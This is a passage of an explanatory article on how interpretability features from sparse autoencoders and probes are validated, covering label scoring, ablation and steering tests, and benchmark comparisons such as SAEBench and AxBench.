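# Validating interpretability features by how well they predict model behavior

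## What does it mean to validate an interpretability feature?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of this work concerns *features*, patterns in the network's internal numbers that researchers give names such as "medical emergency" or "deception". Validating a feature means testing whether it can be trusted to represent what its name suggests, and the test depends on how the feature will be used. An engineer can detect deceptive answers with a feature that correlates with deception, but preventing them requires a feature that helps cause the deception.

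Anthropic's interpretability team worries that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as more of the model's thinking is left unwritten. It therefore sees more urgency in methods that inspect the model's internal numbers directly (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

### From text to features

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads a token's running vector, called the residual stream, computes an update that can draw on earlier tokens, and adds the update to the vector. An activation is a token's vector at one layer. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each activation.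 After the last layer, the model gives every candidate next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities.

Anyone with access to the model can record activations. Reading them is harder, because a single number in the list may respond to several unrelated concepts and a single concept may spread over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to untangle them. It is a small separate network that rebuilds each activation out of a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time. For an activation $x$, the encoder computes a strength for every direction, and the decoder adds the directions up again in those proportions:

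$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

The matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are what the SAE learns, and the function $\sigma$ sets most strengths to zero and leaves none negative. A feature is one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, a direction $d_i$, together with its strength $z_i$ on the token at hand. Training commonly minimizes a loss with two parts:

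$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The left term penalizes reconstruction error. The right term penalizes the total strength of the active features, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. In work first released in 2024, Templeton et al. (2026) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

Neither part of the loss measures what a feature means or what the model does next. An SAE can therefore achieve a low loss without finding the features a researcher is looking for. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known in advance. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered 9% of the true features.

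To train a linear probe, a researcher chooses a concept, collects examples labeled as having it or not, and fits a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, $w^\top x + b$, that is high for examples with the concept and low for those without it. The concept is therefore named before the direction is found, whereas an SAE feature is labeled afterwards by a person or a language model that looks at the texts where it is active. A concept bottleneck model goes further than either by routing its own predictions through named concepts. A probe's success does not show that the model uses the concept, because the activation may contain information that no later layer uses.

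### Three claims and the evidence they need

One might make three claims about a feature: that its label is accurate, that it predicts the model's output, and that changing it changes the output. The rest of this section uses an example in which the feature and all its numbers are invented. Suppose an SAE attached to a medical chatbot has a feature, number 812, labeled "medical emergency", and the behavior of interest is the chatbot's advice to call an ambulance.

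To test the label of feature 812, a judge who sees only the words "medical emergency" reads 200 new passages and guesses which ones activate the feature. Half of them do, so blind guessing would get about 100 right. The judge gets 182 right, or 91%. That is a good result, but it depends on which passages the judge saw. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes a toy dataset in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that responds to one also responds to the other, so testing on that dataset cannot show which label is right. For feature 812, the informative passages would be near misses, such as a calm article about ambulance funding.

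Forecasting tests whether a feature predicts what the model does, rather than what the text is about. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. If the chatbot advises an ambulance on 200 of 500 new prompts, pairing each of those with each of the other 300 gives 60,000 pairs. If feature 812 is stronger on the ambulance prompt in 52,800 of them, its AUROC is 0.88. Whether 0.88 is a good result depends on how well simpler methods do. If counting alarming words in the prompt gives an AUROC of 0.74, the feature passes this test too.

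Neither result shows that the chatbot uses feature 812 to decide anything. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with refusal. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal can be read from that layer, but a different concept in an earlier layer could cause both the activations and the refusal. Researchers have to change the activations to show that doing so alters refusals. Even then, the finding covers only the conditions tested and does not establish that this is *the* refusal mechanism. The paper places both the probe and a label's success at predicting where a feature is active at the lowest level of evidence, which is purely correlational.

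*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 SAE studies, gives the fullest account of what each claim requires. It divides the causal claim in two, because controlling a model through a feature is different from showing that the unedited model relies on it. The table below is a condensed version of the survey's.

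| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label describes the feature | Hand-picked examples that fit | The label predicts, on unseen text, where the feature is active and where it is not | Near misses and counterexamples; the label separates the feature from similar ones |
| The feature predicts or diagnoses | A correlation in the training data | Performance on held-out data against a relevant baseline | Success on new kinds of input, well-calibrated scores, equal supervision for the rivals, checks for confounding |
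| The feature has a role in the model's computation | Features that are active together, or output changes without adequate controls | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Edits that vary only the meaning, controls for reconstruction error, tests of other pathways |
| The feature gives control over a task | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with a check on other abilities | Matched baselines, plus measures of robustness, side effects and persistence |

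Each grade applies to a claim in a particular setting, so one paper can have strong evidence for its labels and weak evidence for its mechanism. By this standard, feature 812 has moderate support in the top two rows and none yet in the others.

### Running a causal test

The basic operation is simple. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, write it as one formula, in which $\tau$ is the strength that the experimenter wants feature $i$ to have:

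$$x' = x + (\tau - z_i)\,d_i$$

Ablation sets $\tau = 0$, which subtracts exactly the feature's contribution, $z_i d_i$. Steering sets $\tau$ above the current value. Nourbakhsh and colleagues raise it by one, two or four standard deviations of the feature's usual strength; others double it, or add a multiple of the strongest feature's value. If feature 812 has strength 6 on some token, ablation subtracts six times its direction, and doubling adds the same amount. The later layers then run on $x'$, and the experimenter compares the output with that of an unedited run. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) notes that ablation has the practical advantage of having no strength to tune.

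Zero is not always a neutral value, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues also try replacing a feature's strength with its average. Similarly, replacing a whole activation with zeros can push the network into states far from its ordinary data and so exaggerate the apparent effect of the removal. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore uses the average activation as its baseline.

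The unedited run needs a careful definition because an SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly. The difference between the activation and the SAE's output is the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$. In some experiments the model continues from the SAE's output instead of its own activation, which *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) calls a reconstructed run. This substitution alone can make the model's predictions much worse. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports results for a layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. With about 19 features active per token, substituting the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's next-token loss by 0.579. In natural-log units, which are usual for this loss, that means the typical probability of the correct token fell by over 40%. With about 626 features active, the loss rose by only 0.007.

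So if someone edits a feature in a reconstructed run and compares the result with the untouched model, the feature gets the blame for everything the SAE lost. Say the model answers 90% of questions correctly on its own, 81% from the reconstruction, and 80% from the reconstruction with one feature removed. The feature accounts for one point out of the ten. The fair comparison for such an edit is the SAE's own unedited reconstruction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the alternative, which is to add the error back:

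$$x' = b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}\,z' + e = x + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

Here $z'$ holds the edited strengths. When nothing changes, $z' = z$ and the model gets its original activation back, so the untouched model is a proper baseline. The single-feature formula above also has this property. The steering method in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) lacks it because it decodes the edited strengths and leaves out the error.

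Validation also needs a random control, since almost any sufficiently large edit to a network's activations will change its output somehow. Nourbakhsh and colleagues apply the same edits to randomly drawn features that are active on the test questions, and check whether editing the chosen features has a larger effect. How the control is drawn matters, because a control that is too easy to beat makes whatever is compared with it look better. Earlier researchers had found that an SAE's reconstruction disturbs GPT-2's predictions more than a random point at the same distance from the original activation. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirmed this for directions drawn evenly from the whole space, but the gap mostly shrank when the random directions resembled real activations, by an amount that varied with the layer.

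A feature's effect must also go in the direction its label implies, however large the effect is. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, looked for features that set off translation in Gemma 2 and found 22 that passed their selection in all four language settings. They then doubled and removed each one. Only one feature had the effects expected of a feature that sets off translation. Doubling it raised a standard quality score by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and removing it lowered the score in every setting, by 0.5 to 5.9 points. Most of the other 21 had little effect. One in a late layer had much larger effects, up to 19.7 points, but doubling it hurt translation every time and removing it usually did too. The 21 are a stricter control than randomly drawn features because they passed the same selection.

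Steering can also seem to work when it has actually broken the text. In an example from Arad and colleagues, steering with a hair-related feature at a suitable strength makes the model write a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair, but at a high strength the model repeats the word "hair" over and over. The repetitive text would score higher on a count of hair-related words, so Arad and colleagues weigh the count against perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model. Strength also matters for the translation feature. Its benefit typically peaked when Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the feature by two or three, and leveled off or reversed at higher multiples.

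Even a clean intervention result can mislead us about how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues construct a toy model with three internal numbers, whose output is the sum of the second and third. Input A gives $(2, 0, 1)$ and input B gives $(0, 0, 0)$, so the outputs are 1 and 0, and the difference comes entirely from the third number. Replacing B's component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ with A's changes B to $(1, 1, 0)$ and raises its output to 1, matching A. This works because the edit uses A's first number, which doesn't affect the output, to raise B's second number, which is normally 0 for both inputs. The edit does control the output, but the model doesn't normally use this direction to produce the difference between A and B.

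The opposite mistake is to dismiss a feature because removing it doesn't change the model's answer. In Munigety's experiment, GPT-2 small had to name the recipient at the end of sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. Ablating name-specific features reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 0.7 logits, but even with fifteen of these features ablated at once, it still chose correctly on 98% of prompts. Other parts of the network may supply the same information.

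The last test of feature 812 is causal. The experimenter takes the 200 prompts on which the chatbot advises calling an ambulance, ablates the feature while keeping the reconstruction error in place, and checks that the replies still read normally. The advice disappears from 6 replies, or 3%. Ablating 20 randomly chosen features of similar strength, one at a time, removes it from an average of 5 replies, or 2.5%. A difference of one reply in 200 is no evidence of an effect, so the feature fails the test. The chatbot may have other ways of producing the same advice, which the experimenter could check by ablating related features together, or later layers may not use feature 812 at all. The hospital could still use the feature to flag conversations for a nurse, but it has no reason to expect that turning the feature down would stop needless ambulance calls.

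## How is a feature's label scored, and what does a high score show?

The features in a trained SAE are directions without labels, and a large SAE has millions of them. That is too many for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have one language model write the labels and another check them. This check produces a label score, which measures how well a label predicts where its feature is active in new text.

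### Writing the label

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a pipeline that several later studies follow. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues ran the model over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens and listed how strongly the feature activated on each. They then asked Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to describe what the passages had in common, and used its description as the label. Labels from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher, and labels from a person scored about the same.

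The label depends on which passages the labeler sees. If the labeler sees only the passages where the feature is strongest, the label tends to be short and specific but fits the feature's weaker activity poorly. If the passages cover all strengths, the label can become too broad to mean much. For example, the strongest passages for feature 812, the invented "medical emergency" feature, might all describe cardiac arrests, while the weaker ones include sprained ankles and insurance claims. "Cardiac arrest" would then be too narrow a label, and "health" would be too broad.

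Some features can't be tested properly. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 30% were active no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15% were never active. They also expect 32-token passages to miss features that depend on longer stretches of text. A feature for deception that builds up over a conversation could easily be missed for this reason.

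Labels can also come from tags people have applied to text. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts. The features they chose and labeled this way worked better for steering than features with the usual model-written labels.

### Predicting where the feature is active

The oldest of the scores is simulation, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 for single neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 wrote a label for a neuron and then, with only the label to go on, predicted how active the neuron would be on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted strengths $p_t$ and the real strengths $z_t$ over the tokens $t$:

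$$S_{\text{sim}} = \frac{\sum_t (p_t - \bar p)(z_t - \bar z)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t - \bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (z_t - \bar z)^2}}$$

Suppose feature 812 has strengths 0, 0, 6 and 9 on the words "He has stopped breathing", and the judge predicts 0, 0, 5 and 10. The correlation is 0.99. It would be the same if the judge had predicted 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

Simulation is expensive. Paulo and colleagues also think it puts the emphasis in the wrong place. A feature is inactive on almost all text, so the main thing a label should get right is whether the feature is active at all. They therefore treat the label as a yes-or-no classifier. In their detection test, the judge reads the label and a set of passages and decides for each passage whether the feature is active anywhere in it. If the judge correctly accepts $TP$ active passages and correctly rejects $TN$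 inactive ones, out of $n$ in total, the score is

$$S_{\text{det}} = \frac{TP + TN}{n}$$

Feature 812 scored 91% on this test. Fuzzing is a similar test for individual tokens. The judge sees passages with some words marked and has to tell which passages are marked correctly. For feature 812, marking "stopped breathing" would be correct and marking "He has" would not. A label that identifies the right words but not the context those words must appear in can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both. With Llama 70B as the judge, they estimate that scoring 100,000 features costs $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation.

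Two detection scores are comparable only if the tests had the same design. Paulo and colleagues used 100 active and 100 inactive passages per feature in their main comparisons. A blog post from EleutherAI, Paulo's research group, describes a version with 5 active and 20 inactive passages. A judge who rejected every passage would score 50% in the first design and 80% in the second. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting detection as an AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5 whatever the ratio of active to inactive passages. According to its subtitle, choices in the pipeline dominate the variance of these scores.

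### Writing text that activates the feature

All of these tests use text that already exists. A generation test works in the other direction: a language model reads the label, writes new sentences to fit it, and the experimenter checks whether they activate the feature. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, count a sentence as a success if the feature's strength on some token exceeds half of $z^{\max}$, the highest strength in ten reference passages. For $N$ sentences $s_1, \dots, s_N$, the score is the share of successes:

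$$S_{\text{gen}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\max_{t \in s_k} z(t) > \tfrac{1}{2} z^{\max}\right]$$

They applied this test and a simulation test to labels made with the method used by Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features and their labels. The table gives the simulation score first, then the generation score.

| Layer | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
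| 3 | 0.62 / 0.26 | 0.68 / 0.22 | 0.68 / 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.64 / 0.25 | 0.65 / 0.30 |
| 11 | 0.67 / 0.30 | 0.65 / 0.12 | 0.70 / 0.36 |
| 23 | 0.52 / 0.12 | 0.65 / 0.09 | 0.64 / 0.28 |

The simulation score is a correlation and the generation score is a success rate, so they can't be meaningfully subtracted. Each cell is also based on only ten features. Still, the simulation scores all lie between 0.52 and 0.70, while the generation scores range from 0.09 to 0.75. You couldn't tell from the simulation scores alone that most sentences written from the Qwen labels at layer 23 fail to activate their features strongly.

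For example, one of those Qwen features was labeled on Neuronpedia as English negative contractions with "n't". Han and colleagues tried "won't" and "don't" and got no activation. The feature turned out to detect the ending of "can't". The broad label still helps predict activation, because a passage that activates the feature will contain "n't" and most other passages will not. But someone writing examples from the label alone will produce many sentences with "won't" and "don't", which don't activate the feature. The label has good recall, because nearly everything that activates the feature fits it, but poor precision, because much of what fits it does not activate the feature.

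*SAGE* is a system of language-model agents that writes several candidate labels, tests each on sentences it generates, and revises them. Its labels raised the generation score in all twelve cells, by 0.11 to 0.55. The simulation score rose in eleven of them, by at most 0.18.

A generation test has the opposite weakness, because a label that names only one of a feature's several triggers can pass every time. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in *SAEExplainer*, where they train a model to write labels by rewarding it when sentences written from a label activate the feature. When training chose among ten candidate labels per feature instead of two, the generation score rose, but the labels described the feature's effect on the model's text less well. They suspect that selecting for high activation makes labels narrower. The half-of-maximum threshold can also penalize a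 good label, because a sentence that activates the feature at 40% of its maximum counts as a failure.

### Do model judges agree with people?

Nearly all these scores depend on a language model's judgment, so it matters whether people would judge the same way. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well labels fit particular passages, using 81 labels and 700 passages. They then ranked the features by human rating and by each automatic score, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical order. Fuzzing matched the human ranking best, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Two scores that take less compute did much worse, at 0.34 and 0.32. One measures how much the label helps a language model predict the passage, and the other measures how similar the label and passage are according to a text-embedding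 model.

A label can score low because the feature has no clear pattern or because the labeler described a clear pattern badly. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, separate these causes by leaving out the label. A judge sees five passages, four of which activate the feature, and has to find the one that doesn't. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose served as the judges and were right 64% of the time on 105 features from a small language model, and 78% when the four activating passages came from the feature's strongest activations. They know what SAE features tend to look like, so other people might do worse.

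A strong model is a reasonable substitute for a human judge on this task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features much as the humans did, with a correlation of 0.83. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two humans' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one human's and 0.69 with the other's. Weak models are not reasonable substitutes, since scores from Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, correlated at only 0.52 with the human scores.

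The human odd-one-out scores also correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores but only 0.48 with detection scores. Part of that gap may arise because fuzzing and the odd-one-out test both mark particular tokens for the judge, while detection doesn't. Whatever the cause, a high detection score is weaker evidence than a high fuzzing score that a person would see a pattern.

He and colleagues tested whether people can use the labels. Three annotators each worked through 50 features. For each feature, they read a label and two passages, and chose the passage they thought activated the feature. The other passage was similar in meaning but left the feature at zero. Guessing would get 25 right on average. The annotators averaged 31.00 correct with Neuronpedia's default labels, 40.67 with Neuronpedia's labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 43.67 with SAEExplainer's labels. He and colleagues did not compare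 human and model judgments feature by feature, but the automatic generation test puts the three kinds of label in the same order, with scores of 34%, 56% and 58% at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. This agreement is some reassurance for SAEExplainer in particular, because its training rewards something very close to what the generation test measures.

People given a feature's default label chose correctly only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

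### Labels that score well and are wrong

Detection scores tend to overstate a label's accuracy because the inactive passages are usually random and include very few near misses. If feature 812 were active only on passages about cardiac arrests, the labels "medical emergency" and "hospitals" would both still separate its active passages from random text about football and tax law.

Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive passages also hides how rarely features activate. Paulo and colleagues report that less than 0.01% of the relevant passages activate a feature. Suppose the judge of feature 812 was right on 91 of the 100 active passages and 91 of the 100 inactive ones. Among 10,000 ordinary passages, about one would activate the feature, and the judge would wrongly accept around 900 others. A label can therefore score 91% even when nearly all the passages the judge accepts don't activate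 the feature.

The remedy is to look for counterexamples on purpose, which Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) call falsifying a label. In a mild version that He and colleagues use and trace to Huang and colleagues (2023), a language model writes five sentences that fit the label and five unrelated ones. The label passes if the first five activate the feature more on average. Although this test is easy to pass, 37% of Neuronpedia's default labels failed it on 300 features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

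Their individual cases resemble the "can't" feature. Neuronpedia labels one Gemma feature as coding syntax related to web development or programming instructions. A sentence about an HTML template, written to fit this label, left the feature at zero. A sentence about Dart, a programming language, activated it at 135.5, well above Neuronpedia's recorded maximum of 80.6. GPT-5 labeled a Llama feature as third-person verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence with "checks", "signs" and "sends" did not activate it. The feature was active on the word "Hates" in film titles.

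In most of these cases, the label names a general category, but the feature responds to a particular word or a narrow set of terms. The mistake is harmless if the category is verbs ending in "-s", but it matters more for a label like "reasoning". If a feature with that label responded mainly to words such as "therefore" and "wait", the label would score well on detection because those words appear in most passages of reasoning and are absent from most other text. But the feature would also be active in a recipe that used the same words. Only a test that separates the words from the reasoning could reveal the mistake.

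Vague labels also make different features look alike. He and colleagues sampled 2,000 Llama features, took the 10% of pairs whose directions were least similar, and measured what share of those pairs had labels among the most similar 10%. If labels were unrelated to directions, the share would be 10%. It was 15.9% for the default Neuronpedia labels, 6.7% for the Claude labels, and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's. Some of these matches could be legitimate, because the least similar directions can include opposites, which may well share a topic. That doesn't explain why the default labels have over four times as many matches as SAEExplainer's on the same features.

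A label can also be accurate only for a feature's strong activations. Paulo and Belrose ran a second odd-one-out test in which all five passages activated the same feature, but one did so at a different strength. If features were either on or off for a single concept, the judge could only guess. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a very weakly activating passage among four very strongly activating ones 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This suggests that weakly and strongly activating passages often differ in some visible way, so a label based on the strongest ones may not cover the rest.

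### What averages hide

Researchers often compare whole SAEs by their average label score. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argue that the usual average is misleading because it counts a feature that is active on half of all tokens no more than one that is active once in a million. They suggest weighting each feature's score $s_i$ by how often the feature is active, $f_i$:

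$$\bar s_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i, \qquad \bar s_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i f_i\, s_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

To make the point, they describe a deliberately bad SAE in which most features each detect one specific pair of words, and only a small remainder reconstruct the activation. With invented numbers, such an SAE might have 9,900 word-pair features, each active on one token in 10,000 with a perfect score of 1, and 100 unintelligible features, each active on half of all tokens with a score of 0. The uniform average is 0.99. But on a typical token about 50 unintelligible features are active and only one word-pair feature, so the weighted average is 0.02. Someone inspecting the features active on an actual sentence would understand almost none of them.

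Real SAEs tend to show the same effect in a milder form. Smith and colleagues compared several SAE designs trained on Gemma 2 9B. The uniform averages showed no clear pattern, but the weighted averages fell in nearly all the designs as more features were active per token. Frequent features also tended to score lower at every level of sparsity.

Frequent features may still be useful. In the discussion of the work, one reader objected that they might be parts of a common concept that takes several directions to represent. If so, the reader argued, breaking them up would improve the scores but move the SAE further from the model's own features. Smith and colleagues agreed that something like this was plausible. Weighting measures how much of the SAE's everyday activity the labels explain, but not whether the unexplained part is noise or something nobody has yet learned to interpret.

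### Good scores from random parts

If label scores measure what an SAE has learned, then an SAE prevented from learning should score badly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, whose authors are Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, tests this on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The paper compares ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the directions are random and never change.
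- In the soft-frozen version, the directions start out random and can move only a limited way. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder's weights are random, so chance largely determines which texts activate a feature. Training sets only the activation threshold and the decoder.

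GPT-4o-mini labeled 200 features from each SAE, using up to 15 of the passages that activated each feature most strongly. A second copy then ran a detection test on 50 active and 50 random inactive passages. With one common SAE design, the ordinary version scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen version 0.88. Labels for the restricted SAEs included meaningful concepts, such as words for kindness and time expressions about deadlines. The soft-frozen SAEs also scored close to the ordinary ones on other standard tests: 0.79 versus 0.85 for reconstruction, 0.69 versus 0.72 for finding single features that match known concepts, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for editing facts.

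The soft-frozen SAE is less random than it sounds, because its directions still have a lot of room to learn. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE's encoder, which the detection test examines, was also free to train. When the encoder's weights were random, the scores were clearly worse, with only about 30% of the features scoring above 0.7.

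The experiment shows that severely restricting an SAE's directions, which are supposed to be its main discovery, barely changes the label score. It doesn't show that random features get good labels. A score of 0.90 is 0.40 above guessing, but it should be compared with the soft-frozen SAE's score, which is only 0.02 lower. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs, and suggest running the same baselines on any new design. Label scores do reflect some real differences. For example, Paulo and colleagues found that SAE features score well above individual neurons.

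SAEs can also find interpretable features in a transformer with random weights, as Heap and colleagues (2025) reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Such a transformer has learned no concepts, but it still starts from the same vector each time a given word appears. That may be enough for an SAE to find features that are active on particular words. A judge could label those features accurately, but the labels would describe regularities in the text, and a high score would not show what a trained model had learned from it.

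### What the scores leave out

The way the scores are computed helps explain the soft-frozen result. Simulation, detection, fuzzing and generation scores all depend on a feature's strength $z_i$ on various texts, which the encoder computes. None of them uses the direction $d_i$, which steering and ablation both act through.

A feature's effect on the output can be easy to describe even when the texts that activate it are not. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature near the end of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple description, and its label gets a detection score of only 0.6. For such cases, they propose scoring a label by how well it matches the text the model writes when the feature is turned up. They also cite Huang and colleagues' finding that existing scores did not capture how well a label predicts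 the effect of intervening on a neuron.

Someone could replace feature 812's direction, $d_{812}$, with the direction of a feature about cooking and leave the encoder unchanged. The feature would still be active on the same passages, so the label "medical emergency" would still score 91%. But turning the feature up would now add the cooking direction to the chatbot's activations.

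## Do sparse autoencoders with better labels steer better?

Swapping one feature's direction for another's separates the label from the effect, but it doesn't reflect how SAEs are built. Training fits the encoder and decoder together, so an SAE whose features get accurate labels might also have directions that steer well. Researchers have tested this with two benchmarks, SAEBench for SAE quality and AxBench for steering. SAEs with higher label scores steer better on average, but the link is weak. Given two SAEs, the one with the higher label score steers better about 65% of the time.

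### SAEBench

Developers of new SAE designs usually judge them by how few features are active per token and how well those features rebuild the activation. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains on these proxies carry over to what people want SAEs for. They scored over 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures, including a label score from a detection test.

Some of the other measures test the effects of changing features. In a test called RAVEL, the experimenter edits features to make the model place Paris in Japan, then checks that it still gives French as the language spoken there. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to mix up two properties, such as profession and gender. The experimenter ablates a few features related to gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognizing professions.

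Karvonen and colleagues found that gains on the proxies do not reliably lead to better practical performance. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and specific features at the same time, rebuild activations slightly worse than the leading designs at the same sparsity. Yet at the usual levels of sparsity, they did best on five of the eight measures, including both tests above.

The label score doesn't track the other measures well either. When Karvonen and colleagues enlarged their SAEs from about 4,000 features to 65,000, label scores generally rose in every design, but most designs got worse at spurious correlation removal. Most also showed more absorption, in which a general feature, such as one for words starting with S, is inactive on some of those words because a more specific feature covers them. Enlarging an SAE to get better labels would therefore often produce features that separate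 concepts less cleanly.

The spurious correlation result deserves little weight, though. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that this score can get worse as an SAE trains. The label score is steadier. Chanin scored one SAE with five random seeds and got a standard deviation of 0.004, so a difference of less than about 0.016 between two SAEs' scores shouldn't be given much weight.

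### AxBench

SAEBench has no test in which the model writes freely while someone steers it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built one. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, using Neuronpedia's feature labels as the concepts. For each concept, they steered the model while it answered ordinary instructions, and a language-model judge gave every reply three ratings of 0, 1 or 2:

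- The concept rating $C$ measures how well the reply includes the concept.
- The instruction rating $I$ measures how closely the reply relates to the instruction.
- The fluency rating $F$ measures how natural the text is.

The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, and it is zero if any of them is zero:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

Suppose someone amplifies feature 812, the invented "medical emergency" feature, and asks the model for a pasta recipe. A fluent recipe with no emergency in it gets ratings of 0, 2 and 2. Its score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is 0, whereas their ordinary average would be 1.33. A fluent account of a heart attack with no pasta in it also scores 0. A good recipe with an awkward warning about choking gets ratings of 1, 2 and 2, for a score of 1.5.

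This makes steering strength critical, since too little leaves out the concept and too much ruins the answer. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on ten instructions per concept. They chose the best strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

They also tested how well each method detects the concept in text. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
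|---|---|---|
| Prompting: tell the model to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT: fine-tune small edits to the activations | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA: fine-tune a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1: train one direction to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means: average activation with the concept minus average without | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
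| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAE features did much worse than prompting and fine-tuning, and worse than a simple difference in means. The lowest score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means at least 83% of the replies got a zero on at least one of the three ratings.

SAEs have one disadvantage in this comparison. They depend on Neuronpedia having labeled the feature correctly, while the supervised methods learn each concept from 144 examples, so a wrong label makes only the SAE fail. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the result, and an AUROC of 0.695 suggests that many features don't match their labels.

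But choosing features that matched the concepts better didn't improve steering. When Wu and colleagues used the same training examples to find the feature that best detects each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. The gap is wider for the linear probe, which has nearly the best detection score and the worst steering score in the table.

### A comparison of 90 SAEs

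In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the two benchmarks together. They trained 90 SAEs, one for every combination of three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE has 16,384 features, of which roughly 50 to 820 are active per token, depending on the sparsity level.

Each SAE has two scores, both averaged over 100 random features with model-written labels. The first is SAEBench's label score, from a detection test with 14 short passages per feature, four chosen because they activate the feature and ten at random. The second is AxBench's steering score, with the feature's label as the concept.

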